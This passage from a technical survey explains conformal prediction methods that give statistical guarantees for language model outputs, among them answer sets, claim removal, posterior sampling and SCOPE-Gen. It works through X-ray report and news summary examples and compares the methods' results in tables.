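Q = exp( log p / ((5 + L)/6)^0.6 ),

where p is the probability of the whole answer and L its length in tokens. The division softens the penalty for length but doesn't remove it. Suppose the model gives every token a probability of 0.8. A three-token answer then scores 0.57 and a 50-token report only 0.05, although the model was equally sure of each word. Nor does a high score reliably mark the better text. For an article about hormone therapy for prostate cancer, one summary scored 0.91 and failed the admission rule, while another scored 0.51 and passed.

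MAX largely outperformed SUM and FIRST-K on excess samples (draws made after the first admissible answer), its clearest advantage. FIRST-K+REJECT kept its sets small but still drew too many answers, because it draws as many for an easy question as for a hard one.

The examples in Quach and colleagues' appendix all use SUM and show its waste. Their stopping threshold for news is 1.02. No quality score can exceed 1, so SUM must keep at least two summaries of every article, even if the first is excellent. For a story about the footballer Jordon Ibe doing the moonwalk, the first summary was already admissible, but the loop made eight more draws and returned seven summaries, five of them admissible. MAX can stop after one draw if the score is high enough, though it makes every allowed draw if no answer reaches the threshold.

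### An X-ray report that passed with the wrong lung

One of the prediction sets shown in the paper contains three draft reports for the same X-ray. The radiologist saw streaky shadows, most likely scars, at the top of both lungs and the base of the left, and nothing acute.

The first draft describes a long-standing partial collapse in the lower left lung and a compressed vertebra. The second describes calcified plaques around both lungs and suggests past exposure to asbestos. Both are inadmissible, and their quality scores total 0.000034, below the stopping threshold of 0.000282. The third reports scarring at the top of the right lung and otherwise clear lungs. It scored 0.00536, about 19 times the threshold, so the loop stopped. All 14 of its labels matched, so the set counted as a success.

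Quach and colleagues point out that the third draft puts the scarring in the right lung instead of the left. But the radiologist wrote "biapical", which means at the top of both lungs, so it is more exact to say that the draft mentions one of three scarred places and omits the left lung entirely. CheXbert can't detect this error because its labels don't distinguish left from right. The draft also mentions calcification in the aorta, which the radiologist did not report, and this didn't change the labels either.

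An error about old scars may do little harm, but a draft that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side could pass the same check. The certified miss rate for this task therefore measures disagreement on 14 labels, and a radiologist might find no acceptable draft more often than that rate suggests. Kladny and colleagues argue that such automatic checks, whether by word overlap or by a trained model, remain a concern in medicine and that experts have to judge the answers.

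The strict CheXbert check can also reject a reasonable draft. On another X-ray, the radiologist saw an enlarged heart and worsening fluid in the lungs (edema). The loop stopped after five drafts, none of them admissible. The fourth seems right in describing an enlarged heart and worsening edema, but it adds that any fluid around the lungs (effusion) is small. Quach and colleagues attribute the failure of both the fourth and fifth drafts to the mention of effusion. The fifth draft, as printed, doesn't mention effusion, so its labels must have differed from those of the radiologist's report for another reason.

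The third draft for this X-ray includes a note that its author discussed the findings with the referring physician by telephone. GPT2-small presumably learned the phrase from real reports. None of the 14 conditions relates to telephone calls, so a draft with an invented call could still pass.

### A news summary that matched at the 19th draw

The second example is an article about part of a boat found off the coast of Oregon, probably washed out to sea by the 2011 Japanese tsunami. The human-written summary mentions that the debris would end up in a landfill, that it contained fish from Japanese waters, and when the tsunami struck. Calibration had switched off the quality filter for news, so the loop discarded a summary only if it was too similar to one already kept. It kept eight of 19 summaries.

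| Draw | Main content besides the find itself | Quality | Running total | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small environmental threat | 0.362 | 0.362 | No |
| 2 | Small threat from invasive species | 0.263 | 0.625 | No |
| 3 | Fish found inside | 0.171 | 0.796 | No |
| 7 | Fish found inside | 0.276 | 1.072 | No |
| 12 | Towed to harbor, no threat | 0.122 | 1.194 | No |
| 13 | Landfill, fish to an aquarium | 0.263 | 1.457 | No |
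| 16 | Small environmental threat | 0.362 | 1.819 | No |
| 19 | Small environmental threat | 0.140 | 1.959 | Yes |

Draws 1, 16 and 19 have practically the same content: a section of boat off Oregon, a probable link to the tsunami and a small threat to the environment. Only draw 19 counts as admissible, so the difference must lie in the wording. A reader who found draw 19 acceptable would also have accepted draw 1 and could have stopped there.

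The duplicate filter missed the repetition for a similar reason. Draws 16 and 19 have a ROUGE-L similarity of about 0.84, just under the calibrated limit of 0.867, because draw 19 has a few extra words. The eight summaries contain perhaps four different accounts.

The printed run also doesn't match the printed settings. With a threshold of 1.02, the loop should have stopped at draw 7 and returned four summaries, all inadmissible. The moonwalk example should likewise have ended two draws earlier. Some of the labels are puzzling too. Draw 19 is labeled admissible, although it shares only five words in order with the printed human summary, which gives a ROUGE-L score of about 0.19 when 0.35 is required. Draw 13 scores about 0.35, right at the limit, but is labeled "False". Perhaps the program compared the summaries with a different version of the reference.

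None of this affects the main results, which are based on thousands of articles. But it does make the example poor evidence for patient sampling, which the 18 failures followed by a success seem at first to support.

A third news set fails more plainly. An independent commission had found that cycling's governing body colluded with Lance Armstrong to cover up allegations. The loop returned two summaries, with fairly high scores of 0.52 and 0.67, but both were about a former official's unhappiness with the verdict and neither mentioned the collusion. The summaries were fluent and the model gave them high probability, so SUM could not detect that they had missed the main point of the story.

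### What carries over to later models

All three models date from 2023 or earlier, with GPT2-small from 2019, and are small by the standards of 2026. The guarantee also holds for any later model that can be sampled, as long as the prompts are independent and the admission rule is sound. Each model, even a new version of the same one, needs its own calibration, because a threshold like 0.000282 reflects the likelihoods that GPT2-small gives to X-ray reports.

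Set sizes are harder to predict. A model whose first answer is right more often should need fewer answers for the same coverage, and should make it possible to meet coverage targets that were unachievable in 2023. Quach and colleagues expect better models, better confidence scores and more calibration data to help. But none of their three models had gone through alignment training, which tends to make likelihoods less reliable, so MAX and SUM could lose some of their advantage over plain counting with later assistants. If a later model gives much the same answer every time, drawing 20 answers will produce a correct one for few of the prompts it initially gets wrong.

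Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) write in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* that even the most sophisticated models still routinely state false claims, and they count answer sets among the ways to deal with this. The number of answers a current model would need for 95% coverage on X-ray reports is unknown and can't be determined from the 2023 curves. Measuring it would require new samples from that model and, ideally, radiologists to judge them.

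## Guarantees for the parts of an answer

A prediction set can meet its coverage target and still leave the reader unsure what to believe. In the X-ray example with the wrong lung, one of the three drafts passed, but a doctor who received all three wouldn't know which one. The failed drafts were also partly right. The first correctly described the outline of the heart as normal, which would have helped a reader who had some reason to trust that sentence.

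### Selecting sentences from a set

Quach and colleagues therefore add a second step, component selection, which works on the finished prediction set:

1. Split every answer in the set into sentences.
2. Give each sentence a confidence score.
3. Highlight the sentences that score at least γ.

Learn then test chooses γ, just as it chooses the sampling thresholds. A calibration prompt counts as an error if even one highlighted sentence is wrong. Let η be the largest share of prompts on which the user accepts such an error. The guarantee is

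P( P(every highlighted sentence is correct | calibration set) ≥ 1 − η ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The guarantee covers all the highlighted sentences for a prompt together, which is stronger than guaranteeing that each one is correct with probability 1 − η. A prompt with no highlighted sentences counts as a success, so the method could satisfy the guarantee by highlighting nothing. To avoid this, Quach and colleagues choose the certified γ that highlights the most sentences on average.

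During calibration, "Conformal Language Modeling" applies γ to all k_max sampled answers, although the set a user receives is usually much smaller. This is safe because the full pool includes every sentence the set could contain, so any error in the set is also an error in the pool. It can also be stricter than necessary. Suppose each draft contributes two highlighted sentences, and each of these is wrong with probability 0.5%, independently. Then a set of three drafts has a wrong highlight 3% of the time, but a pool of 20 drafts has one 18% of the time. A user who tolerates 5% would have to raise γ even though the set already meets that limit. However, using the full pool makes γ independent of the sampling thresholds, so the user can change those without calibrating γ again.

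Each of the two guarantees fails for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets, so both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 90% when δ is 0.05. For a single new prompt, the tolerated errors α and η also add up, so the set contains an admissible answer and has only correct highlights with probability at least 1 − α − η. In the paper's printed examples, α is 0.7 for both tasks, and η is 0.7 for X-rays and 0.3 for news. This bound is therefore zero or less, so the examples have no joint guarantee.

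A sentence counts as correct if its ROUGE-L score against any sentence in the human-written text is at least 0.4. As with whole reports, a missing "no" barely lowers this score, so a sentence with the opposite meaning can pass.

Quach and colleagues compared three ways to score sentences in X-ray reports and news summaries. The first is the likelihood the language model gave the sentence. This depends on the preceding text, so a correct sentence may get a low score because it follows a wrong one. The second is a separate classifier, which for news estimates whether the article supports the sentence. The third is a random score, used as a baseline. At the same error rate, the classifier highlighted more sentences than the likelihoods, and its highlights matched more of the human-written text. Random scores would also satisfy the guarantee, but only with a γ so high that it would exclude most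 correct sentences.

The examples suggest that the safest sentences are often the least informative. For the X-ray with old scars, the method highlighted routine statements such as "AP and lateral views of the chest" and left out the scarring, the main finding in the one admissible draft. For the X-ray with five failed drafts, it highlighted nothing, which is a useful warning. It also highlighted nothing in the summaries about hormone therapy, although one of them was admissible. Quach and colleagues suggest that splitting the text into units smaller than sentences might have helped there.

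### Removing doubtful claims from one answer

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) object that sets of answers are difficult to interpret and act upon. Their method, conformal factuality, returns a single answer and removes its doubtful claims. They still treat the shortened answer as a kind of prediction set. If a model has low confidence that Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm, its answer can be that he was born in Kentucky. This vaguer answer represents the set of all more specific statements that would make it true, and it is correct if that set contains the truth. Removing a claim enlarges the set without requiring a list of its members.

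Calibration needs one answer for each of n prompts. A language model splits each answer into short claims and scores them, and a person marks each claim true or false. Each answer's value is the highest score of any false claim, or minus infinity if there is none. The threshold is the value at rank ⌈(1 − η)(n + 1)⌉ among the n sorted values. For a new prompt, the method keeps only the claims that score above the threshold, and a model merges them into prose.

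The proof is the same as for split conformal prediction, except that the highest score of any false claim replaces the true label's score. The filter therefore removes every false claim from a new answer with probability at least 1 − η. This guarantee holds on average, and coverage has no ceiling because the filter can always return an empty answer, which contains no false claims.

The frequency score worked best. GPT-4 wrote five more answers to the same prompt, and the score was the number of them that supported the claim. Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 prompts from each of three datasets and checked the claims themselves, because they had found many errors in earlier annotations by crowd workers.

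On biographies, only about 25% of GPT-4's original answers had no false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On questions typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points, and on mathematics problems, removing a tenth raised it by about the same amount. The results were unstable because there were so few prompts. Over random splits into 25 calibration and 25 test prompts, the share of answers with no false claims had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, though some of that variation comes from the small test sets.

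In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to compute i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵. It evaluated the middle term incorrectly, and the filter removed that step, leaving the user with a correct partial solution and one term to work out. The filter removed everything from an answer about a Colombian high jumper, and the user got only a suggestion to try a search engine.

Removing claims can also damage the remaining text. In the biography of the para-athlete Sharad Kumar, the filter removed his polio diagnosis but kept a phrase about pursuing his passion "despite his condition". The guarantee also assumes that the merging model adds no claims, but the procedure does not enforce this.

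In mathematics, a later step may depend on one that the filter removed. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the model finds a slope of −3/2 and then uses it to solve for another unknown. If the filter keeps only the second step, the equation may be correct, but the reader can't see where the slope came from. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore judge each step together with the steps it relies on.

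### Two defects and their repairs

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tried to fix two defects in conformal factuality. One is that the guarantee holds only on average over prompts. When they applied the method to biographies, answers about people whose Wikipedia pages get few views contained false claims more often than the target allowed. They let the threshold depend on features of the prompt, which kept the error rate near the target for both obscure and famous people, but answers about obscure people lost more claims.

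The filter also removes too many true claims, because the scores are only weakly related to the truth. Cherian and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, conditional boosting, learns how to combine several scores so that the filter keeps as many claims as possible. On medical questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo, with a 90% target, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

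The second remedy is to lower the target when the answer would otherwise lose too much. The method uses separate data to learn which probability of correctness would let each answer keep at least 70% of its claims, and reports that probability to the user. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required removing nearly the whole answer, but a 63% guarantee left it almost intact. Across the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. They were also accurate, in that answers given a probability of about 70% were free of unsupported claims about 70% of the time.

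This is more honest than a fixed 90% guarantee on an almost empty answer, but users have to check some of the claims themselves. More than a third of answers labeled 63% contain an unsupported claim, and the label doesn't show which claim it is. The scores were so poor on biographies that Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per answer in their main experiment.

The problem remains with later models. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered answers that GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B wrote after searching Wikipedia for evidence. With a 95% target, between 17% and 60% of answers kept at least one claim, depending on the model and dataset.

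The worst case was GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Before filtering, 65% of its answers were fully supported by evidence. After filtering, only 17% of answers were non-empty, and 89% of those were fully supported. Because empty answers count as meeting the criterion, about 98% of all answers met it, but only about 15% were both non-empty and fully supported. The small calibration sets probably made this worse. With 30 calibration questions, a 95% target sets the threshold at the highest score of any unsupported claim in the calibration data, so one unsupported claim with a high score can cause most answers to be emptied.

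In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose the more useful measure of whether the remaining text still contains enough correct information to answer the question. They also point out that a filter can only remove claims. If the model's answer lacks the key fact, filtering can't supply it, but another sample might.

### Sampling an answer instead of editing one

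Emmenegger and colleagues use those other samples in a method from June 2026. It leaves each answer whole and changes which answers the user can receive. It samples from the model's distribution given that an answer's claims score well enough. This conditional distribution is the "posterior" in the paper's title.

A second model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, assuming that the earlier claims are correct, and the answer's score is the product of these. If each score were the true probability that its claim is correct given the earlier ones, the product would be the probability that the whole answer is correct. Ten claims that each score 0.98 give a product of 0.82. If one of them scored 0.5 instead, the product would be 0.42, and the method would reject the whole answer at a threshold of 0.6, whereas a method that removes individual claims might cut one sentence. Longer answers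 also tend to score lower, because each extra claim multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1.

For a new prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Draw M answers and compute their scores. The experiments use M = 20.
2. Discard every answer that scores below a threshold τ.
3. Choose at random between the remaining answers and an abstention, such as "I don't know".

Before the method discards any answers, the abstention has a weight of β = 0.1 and the 20 answers share the other 0.9 equally. The method therefore abstains 10% of the time even if all 20 answers pass, 31% if five pass, 69% if one passes, and always if none do.

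Calibration looks for the smallest τ that keeps the rate of answers with a false claim at or below η. For each calibration prompt, it computes the probability that the random choice in step 3 returns such an answer. This probability doesn't always fall as τ rises. Suppose four of the 20 answers pass and one of them is wrong. The probability of returning it is 16%, but if a stricter threshold removes one of the correct answers, it rises to 19%. Conformal risk control needs a loss that never rises, so Emmenegger and colleagues replace the value at each threshold with the largest value at that threshold or any stricter one. Calling the result H_i(τ) for calibration prompt i, they choose the smallest τ for which

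(H₁(τ) + … + H_n(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ η.

The returned answer then contains a false claim with probability at most η, by the usual argument for conformal risk control. This guarantee holds on average and requires exchangeable prompts, but no assumption about the quality of the scores. It is exact when the method makes its final choice from M fresh answers, as above. The paper proves it only in the limit as M grows for a system that keeps drawing answers until one passes.

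The researchers tested the practical difference with a cap of 50 draws. When they assumed a false answer for every prompt that reached the cap, small values of β missed the strictest targets, but β = 0.1 still met them. When those prompts got an abstention instead, every value of β met the targets.

### Results against claim removal

Emmenegger and colleagues compared their method with claim removal on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers, GPT-4o scored the claims, and GPT-5.4 labeled them true or false and judged how useful the answers were. Their version of claim removal splits answers by sentence and omits the merging step in Mohri and Hashimoto's original method. Both methods met their factuality targets.

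On mathematics, posterior sampling was clearly better at giving the user a complete solution with the correct final answer, counting abstentions as failures. At targets of 60% and above, claim removal left most solutions incomplete, since losing one step is often enough to break a proof. Posterior sampling lost far fewer solutions, and among the answers it returned, the share of complete solutions rose with the target.

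Leaving out abstentions, GPT-5.4 rated the sampled biographies as more complete and helpful than those produced by claim removal at strict targets, with little difference in fluency. With abstentions included, claim removal got the higher ratings, because GPT-5.4 rated a heavily cut biography above a refusal. The researchers didn't collect ratings from human readers, who might disagree.

Posterior sampling also produced a slightly smaller share of biographies with no false claims when it did not abstain. Its guarantee counts abstentions as correct, so the overall rate of correct answers can be higher than the rate among the answers people read. Claim removal has the same weakness because its guarantee counts empty answers as correct.

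Sampling answers requires more generation and labeling than removing claims. Each prompt needs 20 answers with every claim scored, so calibration on 632 biography prompts required labels for 12,640 biographies. Claim removal needs only one labeled answer per calibration prompt, though frequency scoring adds five unlabeled ones.

### A set of answers or one safer answer

| Method | What the user gets | What holds at the chosen rate | When the model does badly |
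|---|---|---|---|
| Answer set | Several complete answers | At least one is admissible | Larger sets or failed calibration |
| Component selection | The same set with highlights | Every highlighted sentence is correct | Few highlights or none |
| Claim removal | One shortened answer | Every remaining claim is true | A very short or empty answer |
| Posterior sampling | One unedited answer or an abstention | The answer has no false claim | More abstentions |

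An answer set suits someone who can recognize a good answer. A radiologist looking at the X-ray can reject a mistaken draft about asbestos in seconds and choose a complete report from the set, whereas removing uncertain claims might have left only a remark about the heart. Someone reading about an unfamiliar politician can't tell which of three conflicting biographies is correct, and may be better served by a single short one.

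An answer can also be true but incomplete. The admission function for a set can require an answer to include every important finding, as the 14-label check for X-rays is meant to do. The guarantees for single answers limit false claims but not omissions, so a report that leaves out a collapsed lung can satisfy them. When a missing fact is as dangerous as a false one, a user has good reason to prefer the set, if somebody has time to read it.

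## SCOPE-Gen: generate first, then filter in separately calibrated steps

Judging answers for calibration can take far more time than reading a set of answers. Conformal language modeling needs 12,000 verdicts for 600 prompts, which would take a radiologist 400 hours at two minutes per X-ray report. Kladny and colleagues designed SCOPE-Gen (Sequential Conformal Prediction for Generative Models) to reduce this burden. In their X-ray experiment, it needed about a fifth as many verdicts and produced sets about half as large.

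Conformal language modeling applies its quality, similarity and stopping rules after every draw, so its three thresholds affect one another. SCOPE-Gen draws all its answers first, then removes some in separate steps, each with its own threshold. Because of this order, each threshold can be an ordinary conformal quantile, and the expert can stop judging a prompt's answers after finding the first admissible one.

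### Three steps with one threshold each

For a new prompt, SCOPE-Gen works as follows:

1. **Generation.** Draw answers one at a time and update a running score that never falls. Stop when the score exceeds t₀, and leave out the answer that pushed it over.
2. **Diversity filter.** Pick one of the answers at random. Then keep picking the answer that is farthest from its nearest neighbor among those already picked. Stop when that distance falls below t₁, and discard the rest.
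3. **Quality filter.** Go through the remaining answers from best to worst. Stop at the first with a quality below t₂, and discard it and the rest.

The running score has three versions, adapted from those of Quach and colleagues, which count the answers, add up their qualities or track the highest quality. The last two also include a penalty for each further draw. Without this penalty, sampling could continue for a very long time when every answer to a prompt has a tiny quality score, because SCOPE-Gen doesn't limit the number of draws for new prompts. For text, the distance between two answers is based on their ROUGE-L similarity.

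The invented example below uses t₁ = 0.3 and t₂ = 0.1 and lists five generated answers in the order the diversity filter picks them.

| Answer | Distance to nearest picked answer | Quality | Diversity filter | Quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | random start | 0.30 | Keep | Keep |
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | Keep | Discard |
| E | 0.45 | 0.25 | Keep | Keep |
| B | 0.12 | 0.40 | Discard | |
| D | 0.08 | 0.35 | Discard | |

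The user gets C and E. B had the highest quality but was too close to C, which the filter happened to pick first. Kladny and colleagues also tried the filters in the opposite order, and neither order gave consistently smaller sets.

The distances can only shrink as the diversity filter proceeds, and the qualities can only fall during the quality filter. A loosened filter therefore keeps every answer it kept before and may add more. In conformal language modeling, loosening a filter could make the loop stop earlier and miss the right answer. That can't happen in SCOPE-Gen because it finishes sampling before it starts filtering.

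SCOPE-Gen requires the model to generate answers that the filters then discard, which Kladny and colleagues list among the method's limitations. They suggest reducing this waste with sampling methods that produce more varied or better answers. The guarantee still holds as long as calibration uses the same sampling method.

### Coverage as a product

The filters never add answers. The final set can therefore contain an admissible answer only if generation found one and both filters left at least one in place. Write A₀, A₁ and A₂ for the events that the set contains an admissible answer after generation, after the diversity filter and after the quality filter. A₂ can't happen without A₁, and A₁ can't happen without A₀, so

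P(A₂) = P(A₀) · P(A₁ | A₀) · P(A₂ | A₁).

If the three factors are at least 1 − α₀, 1 − α₁ and 1 − α₂, coverage is at least (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂). The user picks α₀, α₁ and α₂ so that this product equals 1 − α.

Once the earlier thresholds are fixed, each factor depends on only one threshold. To calibrate generation, SCOPE-Gen draws answers for each calibration prompt until one is admissible and records the running score at that point. A new prompt has an unobserved score defined the same way, and its set contains an admissible answer exactly when that score is at most t₀. The argument is the same as for the image classifier, with the score at the first admissible answer replacing the true label's score.

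If this step has 200 calibration prompts and α₀ = 0.248, the rank is ⌈0.752 × 201⌉ = 152. If the running score counts draws and the 152nd smallest score is seven, every new prompt gets seven draws. During calibration, Kladny and colleagues cap the draws at 20 and give a prompt an infinite score if none of the 20 is admissible. Calibration fails if more than 48 of the 200 prompts have infinite scores, because the threshold, the 152nd smallest score, is then infinite too.

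Each filter's factor is a probability conditional on the previous step succeeding, so the filter must be calibrated on prompts for which that step succeeded. SCOPE-Gen runs the earlier steps on a fresh group of prompts and drops any prompt whose resulting set contains no admissible answer. For each remaining prompt, it goes through the set in the filter's order until it reaches an admissible answer, then records the distance or quality at that answer as the prompt's score. The remaining prompts are a sample from the population the factor refers to, so a quantile of their scores gives the filter's threshold.

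A filter can't make calibration fail. With α₁ = 0.035, the quantile is finite only if at least 28 prompts remain. If fewer remain, the threshold is infinite and the filter keeps everything.

### Why each step needs its own prompts

SCOPE-Gen splits the calibration prompts into three groups, one for each step. The threshold t₀ depends on the prompts in the first group but not on a new prompt, so the sets it produces for the first group are not exchangeable with the set it produces for a new prompt. Reusing the first group to calibrate the diversity filter would therefore invalidate the quantile argument.

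Using separate groups of prompts also justifies multiplying the guarantees. The generation guarantee holds only on average, so a particular t₀ may be too low by chance. Because the diversity filter is calibrated on fresh prompts, it keeps an admissible answer with probability at least 1 − α₁ whatever the value of t₀. Coverage after the filter is therefore at least (1 − α₁) times the coverage after generation for every t₀, and so also on average. If the same prompts set both thresholds, a low t₀ might tend to coincide with a strict filter, and average coverage could fall below the product.

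The split leaves less data for each threshold. Kladny and colleagues say this makes the thresholds more variable and the sets larger. They suggest instead controlling the family-wise error rate over the three steps, which would require three tests rather than one for every configuration in a grid.

### Stopping at the first admissible answer

If the first two of 20 answers to a calibration prompt are wrong and the third is admissible, SCOPE-Gen needs the expert to judge only those three, because the other 17 can't change the prompt's score. Conformal language modeling needs those judged too, because some configurations discard the third answer and their success then depends on the later ones.

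Calibrating the filter steps also takes few expert verdicts, because their sets usually hold far fewer than 20 answers and the expert again stops at the first admissible one. A version of SCOPE-Gen without filters needs more verdicts. With α = 0.35 and the sum score, it used 6.5 per X-ray prompt, against 3.9 for the full method, because all its calibration prompts were used for the generation step, where the expert checks all 20 answers if none is admissible.

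This procedure makes labeling less convenient. The experts have to finish the first group of prompts before anyone can build the sets for the second. If the user later changes α, the filter steps get different sets, which may need new verdicts. Conformal language modeling requires a complete table of verdicts, but that table can be reused for any number of settings.

The code release by Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, *Sequential Conformal Admissibility Control for Generative Models (SCOPE-Gen)*, takes as input a table with a verdict on every sampled answer to every calibration prompt. The savings in the experiments are therefore based on counts of the verdicts an expert would have needed to give. To get these savings in practice, a hospital would have to adapt the code to request verdicts one at a time.

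### Dividing the tolerated miss rate

With α = 0.3, an equal division gives each step a miss rate of 0.112, since 0.888³ ≈ 0.70. Kladny and colleagues instead give most of it to generation:

1 − α₀ = 0.7^(4/5) ≈ 0.752, and 1 − α₁ = 1 − α₂ = 0.7^(1/10) ≈ 0.965.

Generation may thus fail to produce an admissible answer on 24.8% of prompts, and each filter may remove the last admissible answer on 3.5% of the prompts that still have one. The success rates again multiply to 0.70.

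The uneven division makes sense because only generation is limited by the coverage ceiling. A filter can always become safer by removing less. With 200 prompts for generation, the equal division would allow 21 prompts to have no admissible answer in 20 draws, while the uneven one allows 48. This leaves the filters very little room for error, so they can't remove much. When a task needs only one calibrated filter, that filter gets all the remaining tolerance, about 6.9%.

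### Results on four tasks

Kladny and colleagues compared SCOPE-Gen with conformal language modeling on the three text tasks of Quach and colleagues and on one chemistry task. They changed the trivia model to LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, and they counted an X-ray report as admissible if its CheXbert labels had an F1 score above 0.6 against the radiologist's report. (F1 combines the share of reported findings that are right with the share of true findings that the report includes.) The earlier criterion, which required all 14 labels to match, had left only about 30% of the reports admissible.

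In the chemistry task, DiGress, a model that generates molecular graphs, had to complete a drug-like molecule after one atom was removed. Only the original molecule counted as admissible, and DiGress was limited to 40 draws.

Each of the 300 repeats used 600 prompts for calibration and 300 for testing, with α = 0.3 and the sum score. In the table, CLM stands for conformal language modeling.

| Task | Method | Verdicts per prompt | Set size | Calibration time (seconds) | Failed calibrations |
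|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | CLM | 6.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.03 | 0% |
| X-ray reports | CLM | 20.0 | 14.4 | 113.7 | 24.0% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 4.2 | 7.4 | 0.07 | 20.3% |
| News summaries | CLM | 20.0 | 6.7 | 105.9 | 2.3% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.06 | 5.7% |
| Molecules | CLM | 19.3 | 17.4 | 15.9 | 9.7% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 8.6 | 9.4 | 0.09 | 9.7% |

SCOPE-Gen needed fewer verdicts on every task. The advantage was smaller for trivia questions and molecules, where the model often repeats itself and one verdict covers all copies of an answer. On X-ray reports, the total for 600 prompts fell from 12,000 verdicts to about 2,500. At two minutes per verdict, this reduces the time from 400 hours to 84.

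In practice, SCOPE-Gen saves at most two minutes of computing per calibration, which hardly matters unless someone repeats the experiment many times, say 300. The measured times exclude generating the answers and obtaining their verdicts, scores and similarities.

On news summaries, SCOPE-Gen failed more than twice as often as conformal language modeling. Its generation step is calibrated on only part of the prompts and gets only part of the tolerated miss rate, so drawing many hard articles by chance is more likely to make the threshold infinite. With the same score and a slightly looser target, α = 0.35, SCOPE-Gen never failed on any task, and conformal language modeling failed only on X-ray reports, 1.7% of the time.

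Kladny and colleagues also tested whether capping the draws at ten would reduce the number of verdicts that conformal language modeling needs. With this cap, calibration failed far more often, as described earlier. The returned sets for X-rays contained 16.2 reports on average, which is impossible with ten draws, so the evaluation must have allowed more draws than the calibration did. Extra draws can only add answers, so the guarantee still holds, but this variant's set sizes are too large for a fair comparison.

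### Where the smaller sets come from

The appendix gives results for other scores and for SCOPE-Gen without its filters. These are the mean set sizes at α = 0.4:

| Task | CLM, sum | CLM, max | SCOPE-Gen, sum | SCOPE-Gen, max | Generation only, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 1.40 | 1.17 | 0.92 | 1.24 | 1.48 |
| X-ray reports | 8.11 | 7.87 | 3.61 | 3.62 | 2.89 |
| News summaries | 2.82 | 1.77 | 1.38 | 2.04 | 1.59 |
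| Molecules | 9.95 | 1.93 | 5.86 | 5.94 | 5.54 |

The choice of score matters a great deal for conformal language modeling. With the max score, its sets were smaller than those of SCOPE-Gen with the same score on three of the four tasks. If each method uses its better score from the table, SCOPE-Gen produces smaller sets on the three text tasks, but its sets of molecules are still three times as large as those of conformal language modeling. One possible reason is that conformal language modeling searches all combinations of thresholds and can allocate nearly all the tolerated misses to whichever control reduces set size most, while SCOPE-Gen has to divide them among the steps in advance.

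More surprisingly, the last column shows that generation alone gave smaller sets than the full method on X-ray reports and molecules, with all three running scores and at both α = 0.35 and α = 0.4. The filters remove answers, but they also use calibration prompts and part of the tolerated miss rate, so generation has to draw more answers. On these two tasks, the filters removed fewer answers than the extra ones generation had to draw. The filters always helped on trivia questions, and they helped in five of the six comparisons on news summaries.

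On X-ray reports, a simple stopping rule with one threshold, calibrated by a quantile on all the prompts, did even better than SCOPE-Gen, so SCOPE-Gen's advantage over conformal language modeling there can't come from its filters. The diversity filter may still be useful if it gives the radiologist three different drafts instead of three versions of one, which the number of drafts doesn't measure. The filters may also suit someone short of expert time, because they reduce the number of verdicts experts have to give.

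The appendix compares the two methods' answers to ten randomly chosen trivia questions, with α = 0.2 and 1,200 calibration prompts. Conformal language modeling returned 39 answers in total and covered eight questions, while SCOPE-Gen returned 22 and covered seven. The difference was a question about the sport in which a ringer scores three points. Conformal language modeling listed horseshoes last among five guesses, while SCOPE-Gen returned only bowling, darts and bocce.

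For one X-ray, conformal language modeling returned 19 reports, too many to be useful as drafts, and SCOPE-Gen returned five of those 19. CheXbert classified three of the five as admissible, but its classifications are hard to accept. The radiologist had found a dense area in the lower left lung that could be partial collapse, perhaps with pneumonia from inhaled material. The closest draft, which described a collapsed lower left lobe and possible aspiration, failed, while one that mentioned only mild partial collapse behind the heart and slight fluid overload passed.

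### Sets with nothing in them

SCOPE-Gen returned an average of 0.917 answers per trivia question, so its answer set was empty for at least 8.3% of questions. With the count score, the average was 0.938, so at least 6.2% of the sets were empty.

An empty set is always a miss, but at α = 0.4 the user accepts misses on up to 40% of prompts. If the model's first answer is right more than 60% of the time, returning that answer alone already exceeds the target. The method can then still meet the target while returning an empty set when even the best answer's quality is below t₂.

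Generation can also produce an empty set when it uses the sum or max score. The procedure leaves out the answer that pushes the running score above t₀, and a high-quality first answer can do this by itself. Suppose a strong model's first answer is right on 80% of prompts and α₀ is 0.248. Then t₀ may lie below the highest quality scores among these correct first answers, in which case the prompts on which the model is most confident will get empty sets. This doesn't happen with the count score because the first answer always enters the set.

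An easy fix for empty sets is to return a single answer, such as the one with the highest quality. This can only raise coverage, and it brings the average size to at least one, which makes the comparison with other methods fairer. A user could instead treat an empty set as a refusal to answer, but the guarantee doesn't imply that the model would have been wrong on those prompts.

### Comparing an average guarantee with a two-level one

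SCOPE-Gen has an average guarantee and conformal language modeling a two-level guarantee, so the same α would not mean the same thing for both. Kladny and colleagues therefore convert one into the other. If the two-level guarantee tolerates a miss rate of β₁ and lets a share β₂ of calibration sets exceed it (δ in the earlier notation), average coverage is at least (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂), as explained earlier. This is an average guarantee with

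α = 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) = β₁ + β₂ − β₁β₂.

For a given α and β₂, solving for β₁ gives

β₁ = (α − β₂) / (1 − β₂).

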